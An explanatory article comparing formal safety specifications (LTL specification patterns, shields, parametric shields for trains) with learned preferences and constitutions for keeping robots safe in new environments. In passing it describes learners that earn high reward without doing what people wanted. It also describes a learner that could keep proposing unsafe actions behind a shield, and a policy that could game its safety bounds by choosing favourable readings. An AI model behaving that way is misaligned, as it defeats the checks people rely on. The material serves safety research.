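# Can parameterized safety specifications transfer across tasks where learned preferences fail?

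## What is being compared, and what counts as transfer

A safety specification states which sequences of events a machine may produce, precisely enough for a program to check. "The robot never stands on a wheelchair ramp that somebody is trying to use" becomes a specification once an engineer has decided how the robot detects ramps and people. Many specifications have the same form, so engineers keep reusable formulas with blanks to fill in, which are called *parameterized* specifications. For example, "never X while Y" can be filled in for a ramp, a lift or a hospital ward. By contrast, developers of today's large AI models mostly fit a scoring function to judgements of good and bad behaviour, or write principles in ordinary language and train the model on them.

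People write rules and give judgements with certain situations in mind, but the machine then ends up in others, which is a problem for all of these approaches. Formulas might cope better, because "never" means the same thing on every street, whereas a function fitted to examples may go wrong on inputs unlike them. But formulas may also fail, because something still has to recognise the ramp in each new situation.

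### One robot, three approaches

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street when she found a delivery robot stopped on the curb ramp ahead of her. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and that she got out only by forcing her chair up the curb beside the ramp. Within two hours of her complaint, the university announced that it was pausing its trial of the Starship Technologies robots, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*.

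An engineer who has to keep a robot like this one from endangering people could write a formula and have a program enforce it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe such a program, called a *shield*, for machines that learn by trial and error. They compute it in advance from the formula and a simplified model of how actions change the surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. The shield needs the model because it must act before anything goes wrong. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before it reaches the edge.

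She could also collect people's judgements instead of writing a rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that nobody knows how to write a good score for cleaning a table in terms of a robot's sensors, and that a rough attempt often yields a robot that earns a high score without doing what people wanted. They instead show a person two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and ask which is better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and a second network learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. For the delivery robot, raters would watch pairs of clips filmed at street corners and presumably favour those in which the robot hangs back, without anyone having to write a rule that mentions ramps.

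Or she could write principles, such as "do not obstruct people" and "take special care around those who cannot easily step aside." A document of such principles is called a *constitution*. The AI company Anthropic, which published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, has Claude use the text to produce training examples and rank possible responses, then trains later versions on the results. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. Constitutions can also work without training. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, place the rules in the prompt, the text that a model receives before its task. They recall roboticists' answer in 2009 to a question about building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Models that read English and interpret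 camera images have removed that particular obstacle.

In practice the approaches mix. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would give if it worked. Human judges' intuitions and preferences are near the bottom, natural language interpreted by an opaque AI system is a step higher, and hand-written formal rules for a limited set of properties are above that. Formulas whose terms are neural networks are one step further up, with logic supplying the "never" and a learned component recognising the ramp. The paper argues for formal guarantees, and its ranking reflects that. The ranking also doesn't account for how likely each approach is to succeed or how many kinds of harm it covers.

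### Environments, policies and traces

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the people are. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as braking or turning left. The *environment* is whatever the robot acts on. Its usual model is a Markov decision process, which Alshiekh and colleagues write as (S, s_I, A, P, R). S is the set of states, s_I is the starting state, and A is the set of actions. The function P gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. These probabilities are the *dynamics*. The function R assigns a numerical reward to each move from one state to another.

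A *policy* is a function from states to actions. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Formulas refer to states only through *atomic propositions*, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "a person is near the ramp". *Grounding* connects these propositions to actual cameras, maps and objects. A *trace* records which propositions were true at each time step of a run.

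### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The three most common are G, F and U. G φ, read "always φ", is true if φ holds at every step from now on. F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds now or at some later step. φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that.

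A robot waits at a corner while a wheelchair user comes up the ramp, then rolls onto the ramp once it is free.

| Proposition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *behind*: the robot is behind the ramp | true | true | false |
| *clear*: nobody is on or approaching the ramp | false | false | true |

By default, a formula applies from the first step. G *behind* is false here because the robot has left its place by step 3. G (*behind* or *clear*) is true because at each step either the robot is back from the ramp or there is nobody to obstruct. F *clear* is true because the ramp is clear at step 3. *Behind* U *clear* is true because the robot stayed behind the ramp at steps 1 and 2, and the ramp became clear at step 3. Less intuitively, *clear* U *behind* is also true, because *behind* already holds at step 1, so there are no earlier steps at which *clear* had to hold.

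LTL is defined over infinite sequences, but this run has only three steps. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a finished run as if its last state repeated forever. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) instead introduced a variant of the logic for finite traces, which is still used, for example in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). The two conventions agree on every formula above, but they can differ on formulas that use a fourth operator, X ("at the next step"). In the finite version, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) defines it, X *clear* is false at step 3 because there is no next step. If the last state repeats, X *clear* is true there.

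### Safety and liveness

If the robot is on the ramp at step 2 while a wheelchair user approaches, nothing it does afterwards can make G (*behind* or *clear*) true of that run. Alpern and Schneider define a *safety property* as one for which every violating trace has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the property. Lamport (2019) notes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that one can therefore always point to the step at which the violation happened.

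A *liveness property* is a requirement that can still be met after any finite part of a run, such as "the robot eventually delivers the parcel." However long the customer has waited, the parcel could still arrive, so no observer can conclude that the requirement has been violated while the run continues.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The robot stays behind the ramp until the ramp is clear" has a safety part (the robot does not leave early) and a liveness part (the ramp eventually clears, which the robot has little control over). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

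These technical senses differ from the everyday ones. Serving customers in the order they asked is a safety property, though nobody gets hurt if it fails. "The robot eventually moves off the ramp" is a liveness property, even though a robot that failed to move put Ackerman in danger. The robot did not violate that property while she sat in the road, because it might still have moved. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, as in "The robot leaves the ramp within five seconds of a person's approach." Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. Their shields enforce only safety properties, so they may not be able to guarantee a requirement phrased without a deadline.

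### Four kinds of change

"New environment" covers several different things, and the parts of the model above help to separate them.

In a *task change*, only the goal changes. The robot that carried lunches now collects library books, so its reward function R is different. The streets, the brakes, the ramps and the reason for keeping off the ramps all stay the same.

A *dynamics change* alters P, the effects of actions. On icy ground, for example, the same braking command stops the robot a metre further on.

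A *vocabulary change* introduces objects or tools that the existing propositions do not refer to. For example, the robot might move to a city with tram platforms, or its makers might give it an arm that can press lift buttons. The rule "Never stand where people need to get past" makes as much sense on a platform as at a street corner, but someone has to specify how it applies there.

A *new hazard* is a harm that nobody had considered. One morning at the end of August 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco bunched up and clogged a Chicago sidewalk. Coco attributed it to a deployment error that made them all reroute at the same moment as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The report mentions an inconvenienced runner and no injuries. Each robot could have kept a proper distance from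 every pedestrian and the group would still have blocked the way, because a rule about a single robot doesn't cover the group's combined effect.

Real incidents are not always easy to classify. Ackerman told The Pitt News that "people didn't think about it before", which would make the blocked ramp a new hazard. Starship's spokesman said that the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that one intersection. On his account, the rule existed but its grounding was wrong. The difference matters because correcting the map fixes a grounding error but not a missing rule. Ackerman doubted that there was any spot where a robot could wait without causing the problem.

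### Which part transfers

People who say a safety measure "transfers" may mean a formula, an enforcing program, a reward function or a trained policy. On the icy morning, some of these can still work while others fail. The formula G (*behind* or *clear*) is still the right requirement as written. The shield may now let the robot brake too late, because its model underestimates the robot's stopping distance on ice. A reward model that learned to mark down near misses might still rank clips correctly, but the policy that learned from those scores on dry ground may slide onto the ramp.

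A change of task, by contrast, doesn't necessarily require a new shield. A shield depends on the safety formula and the model of the dynamics, and neither refers to the lunch run, so in principle the same shield can monitor the book run, though the policy underneath needs retraining. *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that when the specification is built into the controller itself, engineers have to rebuild the controller whenever the objectives, the environment or the rewards change. A separate shield avoids some of that work by treating the policy as a black box.

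Constitutions have the same split between the text and the behavior it produces. Anyone can reuse the sentence "do not obstruct people" unchanged in a new city, but whether the model acts on it there depends on the trained policy. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system may fail to adopt its goals as intended even when people have specified them correctly, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution.

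### Three yardsticks

The most direct comparison is of *behaviour in new environments*, meaning how often the machine does something unsafe after one of the four changes. It also needs a measure of whether the machine still does its job, because a robot that never leaves the depot would avoid blocking ramps without doing any work.

*Coverage* is the range of harms that an approach addresses. A shield protects only against what its formula mentions, and Sermanet and colleagues point to common-sense constraints that are hard to list fully, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Raters can object to things that no one thought to list, but only if the clip shows them. Two seconds of a robot standing still on a ramp look harmless when the wheelchair is out of frame. Broad principles are meant to cover even more. Anthropic argues that specific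 rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations the rule-writers did not anticipate, and it keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 with a similar aim, so that models would use good judgement where the instructions run out. Both developers are describing what they hope for.

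*Human work* is hard to add up because the visible part is often only a small share of it. Writing one formula may take an afternoon, but modelling the dynamics and grounding each proposition takes far longer. Raters need only seconds per comparison, but training may require thousands of comparisons. Writing a constitution takes little work compared with checking whether a model follows it. The most important measure for transfer is how much of this work people have to repeat each time the robot moves to a new city.

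## Specification patterns: reusable formulas with blanks to fill

G (*behind* or *clear*) is short enough to check by eye. Many ordinary requirements turn into formulas that are not, and software engineers knew this well before delivery robots existed. By the 1990s they had *model checkers*, programs that search all possible runs of a simplified system for one that violates a formula. The search needed little help from people, but somebody still had to write the formula. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of an elevator. Between the time somebody calls it to a floor and the time it opens its doors there, it may arrive at that floor at most twice, so in effect it may pass a waiting passenger once. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the LTL formula is:

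```
G ((call ∧ F open) →
    ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
    ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
    ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
    ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
    (¬atfloor U open))))))))))
```

The first line picks out the calls after which the doors eventually open. The next four lines represent stages of the wait: away from the floor, at the floor, away again, and at it again. Each "open ∨" lets the wait end at that stage. Allowing a third arrival would take two more lines. If a bracket is misplaced but the brackets still balance, a model checker will accept the formula and check the wrong requirement.

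As a remedy, Dwyer and colleagues first proposed in 1998 a catalogue of formulas that experts had already worked out, with letters as placeholders for the specifics. They borrowed the idea from design patterns, which are named solutions to recurring problems that programmers share. Each entry has a name, a plain statement of its purpose, the formula in several formal languages, known uses and links to related entries. They expected a short catalogue to cover much of what people needed, because people seemed to use only a few of the many things a logic can express. Their survey of 555 specifications supported this.

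### Eight patterns

A *pattern* describes what must or must not happen. The catalogue has eight, shown here with examples for a hospital delivery robot.

| Pattern | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | The robot never enters the operating theatre. |
| Universality | P holds throughout | Its warning light stays on. |
| Existence | P happens at some point | It returns to its charger. |
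| Bounded existence | P happens at most (or at least) k times | It tries a jammed door at most twice. |
| Precedence | P happens only after S | It enters a room only after getting permission. |
| Response | S follows whenever P happens | It stops after someone presses the stop button. |
| Precedence chain | One sequence happens only after another | It releases medicine only after scanning a badge and then a wristband. |
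| Response chain | One sequence follows whenever another happens | After a collision, it stops and then calls an operator. |

Over a whole run, absence is G ¬P, universality is G P, existence is F P and response is G (P → F S). Absence, universality, precedence and "at most k times" are then safety properties. Existence and response are liveness properties, which the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues do not enforce. Written as a plain response formula, the stop-button rule in the table allows the robot to stop an hour after the button is pressed, even though it seems the most safety-critical of the eight.

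### Five scopes

The *scope* is the part of the run over which the pattern must hold. Suppose the robot carries medicine and its drawer must stay shut. Let *packed* be true at the step when the pharmacist has just shut the drawer, *arrived* when the robot reaches the right nurse, and *drawer* whenever the drawer is open. The formulas below fill in the absence templates from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, on the Specification Patterns catalogue's website. The last one uses W ("weak until"), which works like U except that the second condition need never come true if the first holds forever.

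| Scope | Formula for "the drawer stays shut" |
|---|---|
| Global (the whole run) | G ¬*drawer* |
| Before *arrived* | F *arrived* → (¬*drawer* U *arrived*) |
| After *packed* | G (*packed* → G ¬*drawer*) |
| Between *packed* and *arrived* | G ((*packed* ∧ ¬*arrived* ∧ F *arrived*) → (¬*drawer* U *arrived*)) |
| After *packed* until *arrived* | G ((*packed* ∧ ¬*arrived*) → (¬*drawer* W *arrived*)) |

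*Property Specification Scopes* sets out a few conventions. A scope includes its first step but not its last, so the drawer may open at the moment the robot arrives. "Before" and "after" refer to the first occurrence of the event that marks off the scope. If that event never happens, the run satisfies the requirement automatically.

The last two scopes are similar but differ when the robot never arrives. Suppose somebody opens the drawer in a corridor and takes the medicine, and the robot then gives up on the delivery. The run satisfies the "between" formula, which covers only stretches that end in an arrival. It violates the "after … until" formula as soon as the drawer opens. For most safety rules, people presumably mean "after … until".

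To use the catalogue, an engineer finds the pattern, then the scope, and replaces the letters. In the elevator requirement, "at most twice" indicates the bounded existence pattern, and "between the time … and the time …" gives the scope. She substitutes *atfloor* for P, *call* for Q and *open* for R, and doesn't have to write the nested brackets herself. A blank may also hold a compound condition. One elevator rule in Specification Patterns' *Survey of Property Specifications* uses the response pattern with global scope. It requires that whenever someone presses the button on landing i, the elevator must later be at floor i with its doors open. The i is also a blank, so the entry stands for one formula per floor.

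### One formula for files and rooms

Rules such as "ask first" and "check first" are precedence requirements. For the whole run, the 1999 formula is

F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P)),

where P is the act that needs a precondition and S is the precondition. (Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G.) The part before the arrow excuses runs in which P never happens. In every other run, P must stay false until a step at which S is true and P is still false.

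For "delete a file only after a backup", P becomes *delete* and S becomes *backup*:

F *delete* → (¬*delete* U (*backup* ∧ ¬*delete*)).

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, *backup* | false | true | false |
| Run A, *delete* | false | false | true |
| Run B, *backup* | false | false | true |
| Run B, *delete* | false | true | false |

Both runs contain a deletion, so the part after the arrow has to hold. In run A, step 2 has a backup and no deletion, and nothing was deleted at step 1, so the run passes. Run B fails because its only step with a backup and no deletion is step 3, after the program has deleted the file at step 2. Adding more backups after the deletion would not change this.

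The formula for "enter a room only after permission" is F *enter* → (¬*enter* U (*permission* ∧ ¬*enter*)). The truth values in the table stay the same, but run A now describes a robot that gets permission and then enters, and run B describes one that enters and gets permission afterwards. The check gives the same results because it uses only the order of the truth values. The file server and the hospital differ in grounding, which is how a machine can tell that a backup is complete or that a nurse has said yes.

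Now suppose the hospital wants fresh permission every night. The pattern is still precedence, but the scope becomes "after *nightfall* until *morning*", and the template gives

G ((*nightfall* ∧ ¬*morning*) → (¬*enter* W (*permission* ∨ *morning*))).

A robot that gets permission in the afternoon and enters at midnight satisfies the global formula, since permission came before entry. It violates the new formula because it entered before morning without first getting new permission after nightfall.

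The new blank is easy to fill wrongly. *Nightfall* has to be true only at the step when night begins. If the engineer uses *night*, which is true at every step until morning, the rule restarts at every step, and the robot may enter only at the exact step when someone gives permission. A later extension of the catalogue, *Events in Property Patterns*, adds events like nightfall, defined as changes in a variable's value.

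### Blanks for time, chance and place

In the original catalogue, patterns fix the arrangement of the operators and leave blanks for events, conditions, scope limits and the number k. Some blanks also accept a whole formula. For example, filling universality with F *depot* gives G F *depot*, which requires the robot to keep returning to the depot. Dwyer and colleagues caution that such substitutions are safe only for some patterns and scopes.

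Later catalogues added other kinds of blank. Konrad and Cheng (2005) studied timing requirements for industrial embedded systems and produced patterns with blanks for amounts of time. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, these patterns cover how long a condition lasts, how often something recurs, and how soon one event must follow another. *Bounded Response*, a pattern of the last kind from another collection, has the formula G (P → F≤τ S), where τ is the longest permitted delay. In its example, a user must learn of a suspected malfunction within 11 time units. With such a deadline, a shield could in principle enforce the stop-button rule.

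Lars Grunske added patterns for probabilistic requirements, with an extra blank for the probability. An engineer could then require that the robot stop within two seconds with probability at least 0.999, which is more realistic for brakes that occasionally fail. *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns* (Autili, Grunske and colleagues, 2015) combines the ordinary, timed and probabilistic patterns in one catalogue. It uses a structured English grammar, so users can choose from set phrases instead of writing symbols.

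For mobile robots, the blanks are mostly places. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) derives 22 patterns from requirements in the robotics literature, with blanks for robots, locations, actions and conditions of the environment. Several patterns exist because everyday instructions are ambiguous. "Visit the kitchen and the office" may mean in either order, or the kitchen first. An expert who means the kitchen first might write F (*kitchen* ∧ F *office*), but a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again also satisfies that formula. The "ordered visit" pattern rules this out by adding ¬*office* U *kitchen*. A stricter version also forbids a second trip to the kitchen before the office.

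These templates remain in use. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) starts from those of Dwyer and Menghi and uses a small language classifier to fill in the blanks. Given "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the classifier determines whether there is a place to visit, whether there is one to avoid, and which place goes in each blank. The result is always a well-formed formula, though it can be the wrong one. For a mine rover, the paper adds its own templates, including one for blasting with a time limit of 30, 60 or 120 seconds. Once the rover has placed a charge, it must be out of the blast zone before the time runs out. To express this in ordinary LTL, the paper adds a proposition that becomes true when the time limit is reached.

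Reusing a template also reuses its mistakes. *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns*, a January 2019 bug report at the German research institute fortiss, describes a tool with one wrong letter in two templates. For "P holds throughout, before R", the tool produced F P → (P U R) instead of F R → (P U R). Suppose a robot's warning light must be on until it docks. If the light never comes on, F P is false, so the faulty formula passes the run. Every user who chose that template got the same error until the project closed the report a month later.

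The original catalogue's website also has a gap. Its formula for precedence "after Q" is G ¬Q ∨ F (Q ∧ (¬P W S)), which a run can satisfy by following the rule after any one Q, although "after" is supposed to mean after the first Q. If Q is *nightfall*, a robot that enters without permission on Monday night but stays out from Tuesday night onwards would pass.

### Choices that a template hides

Users of even a correct template may not notice some of the decisions in it, such as whether S and P may happen at the same step. Moving a file to an archive, for example, might copy and delete it in a single step. The global formula from 1999 rejects this because it requires a step with a backup and no deletion, but the version now on the website, ¬P W S, accepts it. According to a note in the 1999 paper, S must come strictly first, but the LTL formulas for the other four scopes leave out the ¬P that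 would ensure this. An engineer who changed only the scope would therefore also change the verdict on a robot that enters at the moment it gets permission.

A single S can also allow many P's, according to the catalogue's *Precedence Property Pattern* page. One permission could reasonably cover a whole afternoon of trips into the same room. But one backup in January would allow every deletion in December under the file rule, even of files that didn't exist in January. The formula is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to know about files and rooms to see that it is too weak for the file rule. Using a separate proposition for each file, like the lift's separate floors, removes part of the problem. For edits made since the last backup, the engineer can add an absence pattern that forbids deletion between an edit and the next backup. The same addition handles withdrawn permissions.

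People can also make mistakes when choosing between the two kinds of "until". The "past avoidance" pattern of Menghi and colleagues, (¬*enter*) U *permission*, uses the strong until, which requires that permission eventually be given. If it never is, a robot that stays outside the door violates the formula. The same robot would satisfy the formula under the weak until of the original catalogue. Schön and colleagues note this difference when they compare the two sets of templates.

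Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, in *PROPEL*, met this sort of trouble when they tried to express actual requirements with the patterns, which Avrunin had helped to create. They designed a tool that makes the user decide. Their example is an ordinary response requirement: after someone pushes the elevator button, the elevator closes its doors. The tool has the user settle six points:

- whether the button may be pushed several times before the doors close
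- whether the doors may close several times after a push
- whether other events may come in between
- whether the doors may close before the first push
- whether anyone has to push the button at all
- whether the rule applies again to later pushes

Each point has two possible answers, so a one-line requirement has 64 versions. The tool shows the options as alternative English phrases and as a state diagram, and a choice in one view updates the other. In the worked example, the user allows repeated pushes but only one closing, lets other events intervene, forbids closing before the first push, allows the button to go unpushed, and makes the rule repeat. For precedence, the user must likewise decide in the diagram whether a second P needs a new S.

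PROPEL has no option for whether S and P may coincide, because it assumes that two events never happen at once. A designer whose system copies and deletes in one step has to account for that earlier, when deciding what counts as an event. When Smith and colleagues described the tool, they were still building it and had tried the approach on only a few properties.

The answers also depend on what fills the blanks. If a hospital reused the elevator's template for its robot's stop button, the answer "other events may come in between" would let the robot keep driving down the corridor before it stopped.

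## How a shield enforces a specification, and what happens when the dynamics change

A program can check a finished run against a filled-in formula. To enforce the formula, a shield must determine before each action whether the robot could still comply after taking it.

For example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a staircase in cell 4. At each step it goes left or right, and a wall stops it at the left end. The rule is "never in cell 4", written G ¬*cell4*, which is an absence pattern with global scope.

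### From formula to allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues first turn the formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads a trace one step at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. One state means "violated", and the automaton never leaves it. The corridor rule needs only one other state, "no violation so far". Rules about order need more states. For "enter a room only after permission", the automaton has the states "no permission yet", "permission given" and "violated". If the robot enters before it has permission, the automaton moves to "violated". If it enters after permission, the state doesn't change. Algorithms can do this translation for every safety property written in LTL.

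An engineer then supplies a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out details irrelevant to the rule, such as the colour of the walls, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

Next, a program pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the model. Each combined state in this *product* records both the physical situation and what the rule still requires. The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. Besides "violated", the automaton has six states that track how recently the valve moved. Pairing these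 with the model's 100 water levels gives 600 combinations. Two more states, one for violations and one for runs in which the water behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, bring the total to 602.

The program now treats the product as a game. The robot (or the valve controller) picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome that the model permits. The program removes the violating states. It then removes every state where all available actions could lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

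Suppose the tank is down to 1 litre and the valve must stay shut for one more second. Opening the valve breaks the three-second rule and keeping it shut may empty the tank, so the program removes this state. It then removes the state with 2 litres and two seconds to go, because keeping the valve shut there may lead to the state it just removed. With 3 litres and an open valve that the rule allows to close, closing it could lead to these removed states but leaving it open is safe, so the program keeps the state and removes only the action "close".

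The remaining states form the *winning region*. Control engineers call the excluded states the *backward reachable tube*. Methods that learn constraints from demonstrations may recover this whole tube when they are meant to find only the states that violate the specification.

In each surviving state, the shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the winning region. For example, the tank's valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6. In the corridor, the allowed actions depend on the floor, because each step moves the robot exactly one cell when the floor is dry but may slide it one cell further on ice.

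| Cell | Allowed on a dry floor | Allowed on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left, right | left, right |
| 1 | left, right | left, right |
| 2 | left, right | left |
| 3 | left | left |

A step to the right from cell 2 is safe on the dry floor because the robot stops in cell 3 and can turn back. On ice, the robot might slide into cell 4, so the shield blocks the step. The formula and its automaton are the same for both floors, but the program has to solve the game again to get the list for ice.

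### Before or after the learner

A shield can come before the learner and give it a list of allowed actions, which requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. It can instead come after the learner and replace unsafe choices, which works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

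When the shield overrides an action, the designers can either penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that its replacement earned. If they credit it, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even penalties don't ensure that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training in both cases. If someone copied the trained policy to another robot without the shield, that robot could act unsafely.

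Their proof shows that no run violates the formula, during or after training, whatever the learner chooses, and that the shield never runs out of allowed actions. Both results hold if the run starts in the winning region, the model includes everything the real environment does, and the shield receives correct information about the current state. A camera that missed a person would break the last condition. The shield is also as lenient as its model permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a chance of violation that no later choice could eliminate.

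They tried shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the tank. For the grid worlds, the car and the tank, computing the shield took at most about two seconds. The shielded learners earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. In Seaquest the shield made no difference to performance but prevented the violations. These are small problems, and for the grid worlds the model was exact.

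### A wrong model

In the icy corridor, the dry-floor shield will still allow the step right from cell 2, and the robot may end up on the stairs. This does not contradict the proof, because the robot wins the game automatically as soon as the environment does something that the model rules out, such as a slide of two cells. The run then enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call the "paradise state", where the shield no longer guarantees anything.

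An engineer who is unsure about the floor could use the ice model everywhere. In that model a step *may* slide, so it also covers dry floors, and the shield is safe on both. But on a dry floor the robot could then never reach cell 3, even to make a delivery, because the shield blocks the step right from cell 2 and the robot doesn't slide there from cell 1. The engineer could instead compute a separate shield for each kind of floor and switch between them, but the amount of computation grows with every condition that might vary.

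### One proof for many trains

A corridor divides naturally into cells, but a train's position and speed change continuously, so dividing them into cells loses precision and produces a great many states. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't use cells. An engineer writes the shield as a formula with symbols for physical quantities, and proves it safe in a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

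Their introductory example comes from earlier work on train control. A train at position x with speed v must not pass point e, where its permission to move ends. At least once every T seconds the controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The train covers a distance of vT + AT²/2 in T seconds of acceleration and reaches a speed of v + AT. It then needs a distance of (v + AT)²/2B to stop. So the train may accelerate if it could keep accelerating until the next decision and still stop in time.

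Let v = 10 m/s, T = 1 s and A = 1 m/s². In one second of acceleration, the train travels 10.5 m and reaches 11 m/s. If it then brakes at B = 2 m/s², it needs another 30.25 m to stop, for a total of 40.75 m. If wet rails reduce B to 1 m/s², stopping takes 60.5 m and the total is 71 m. The safety requirement is x ≤ e in both cases, but with 50 m of track left, the shield allows acceleration on dry rails and blocks it on wet ones.

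The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. Here it is x + v²/2B ≤ e, which means the train could stop in time if it braked now. The invariant implies safety because v²/2B is never negative, so x cannot exceed e. Braking preserves it because each metre the train moves while braking reduces the remaining stopping distance by a metre. Accelerating preserves it because the controller allows acceleration only if the invariant would still hold after T seconds of it.

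This argument holds for any positive values of A, B and T, so one proof covers every train of this form on every kind of rail. Adapting the shield to wet rails means changing one number before the train sets off. The shield is parameterized much like a specification pattern, except that its parameters are physical constants.

### Bounds from measurements

Someone still has to find the number. In a second version of the example, a command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Worn brakes might lower θ, and a tailwind might raise φ. The controller uses lower and upper bounds on θ and an upper bound on φ, and assumes the worst case they allow.

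Suppose the maximum braking command is 2 m/s² and the controller proposes u = 1 at 10 m/s, again with T = 1. If the only known bounds are that θ lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and φ is at most 0.2, the train might accelerate at 1.4 m/s² and then brake at only 1.0 m/s², so it would need 75.7 m to stop. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.05, the same command needs 43.9 m, so the shield becomes more permissive without a new proof.

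The measurements contain random errors, so a bound derived from them can be wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², then one reading plus 0.95 m/s² is an upper bound with a one-in-a-million chance of being too low. Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 100 readings the margin drops to 0.095 m/s² for the same chance of error.

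In a third version, the track has an unknown slope that varies from place to place. The engineer has to assume a limit on how quickly the slope's effect changes along the track. A reading from farther back on the track is then still useful, with a margin that grows with distance. Combining many readings reduces the random error but means using more distant ones, and the best compromise depends on the track and the sensor.

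Feng and colleagues let a learned policy make this choice. Each new statistical bound also uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designers accept, and the same policy decides how much of it to use and when. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but remain valid. The policy is given only which readings are available, not their values, and it cannot reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Otherwise it might learn to select the most favourable readings, and the stated probabilities would be wrong.

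For a safety budget of ε, they prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof requires the run to start in a state that satisfies the invariant, with correct bounds. The equations must also cover every movement the real system can make, and the sensor errors must follow the stated distribution.

The unknown quantities must also stay fixed during the run. The bounds on θ and φ only tighten, so if it starts to rain halfway, the shield keeps the bounds it obtained on dry rails. Even a shield that detected the rain immediately might not stop the train in time. A train at 10 m/s with 40 m left can stop in 25 m at B = 2, but it needs 50 m at B = 1. To cover such a change, the engineer must include it in the model beforehand, as the paper does for slopes that vary along the track.

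The paper tests the method in four simulated case studies, one of them under two conditions. The "fixed" shield is the same shield with the measurements switched off.

| Case study | What is unknown | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttling over one hill | slope | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks: irregular slopes, accurate sensor | slope | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
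| Train on varied tracks: regular slopes, noisy sensor | slope | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | position of the bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | whether the intruder is also avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

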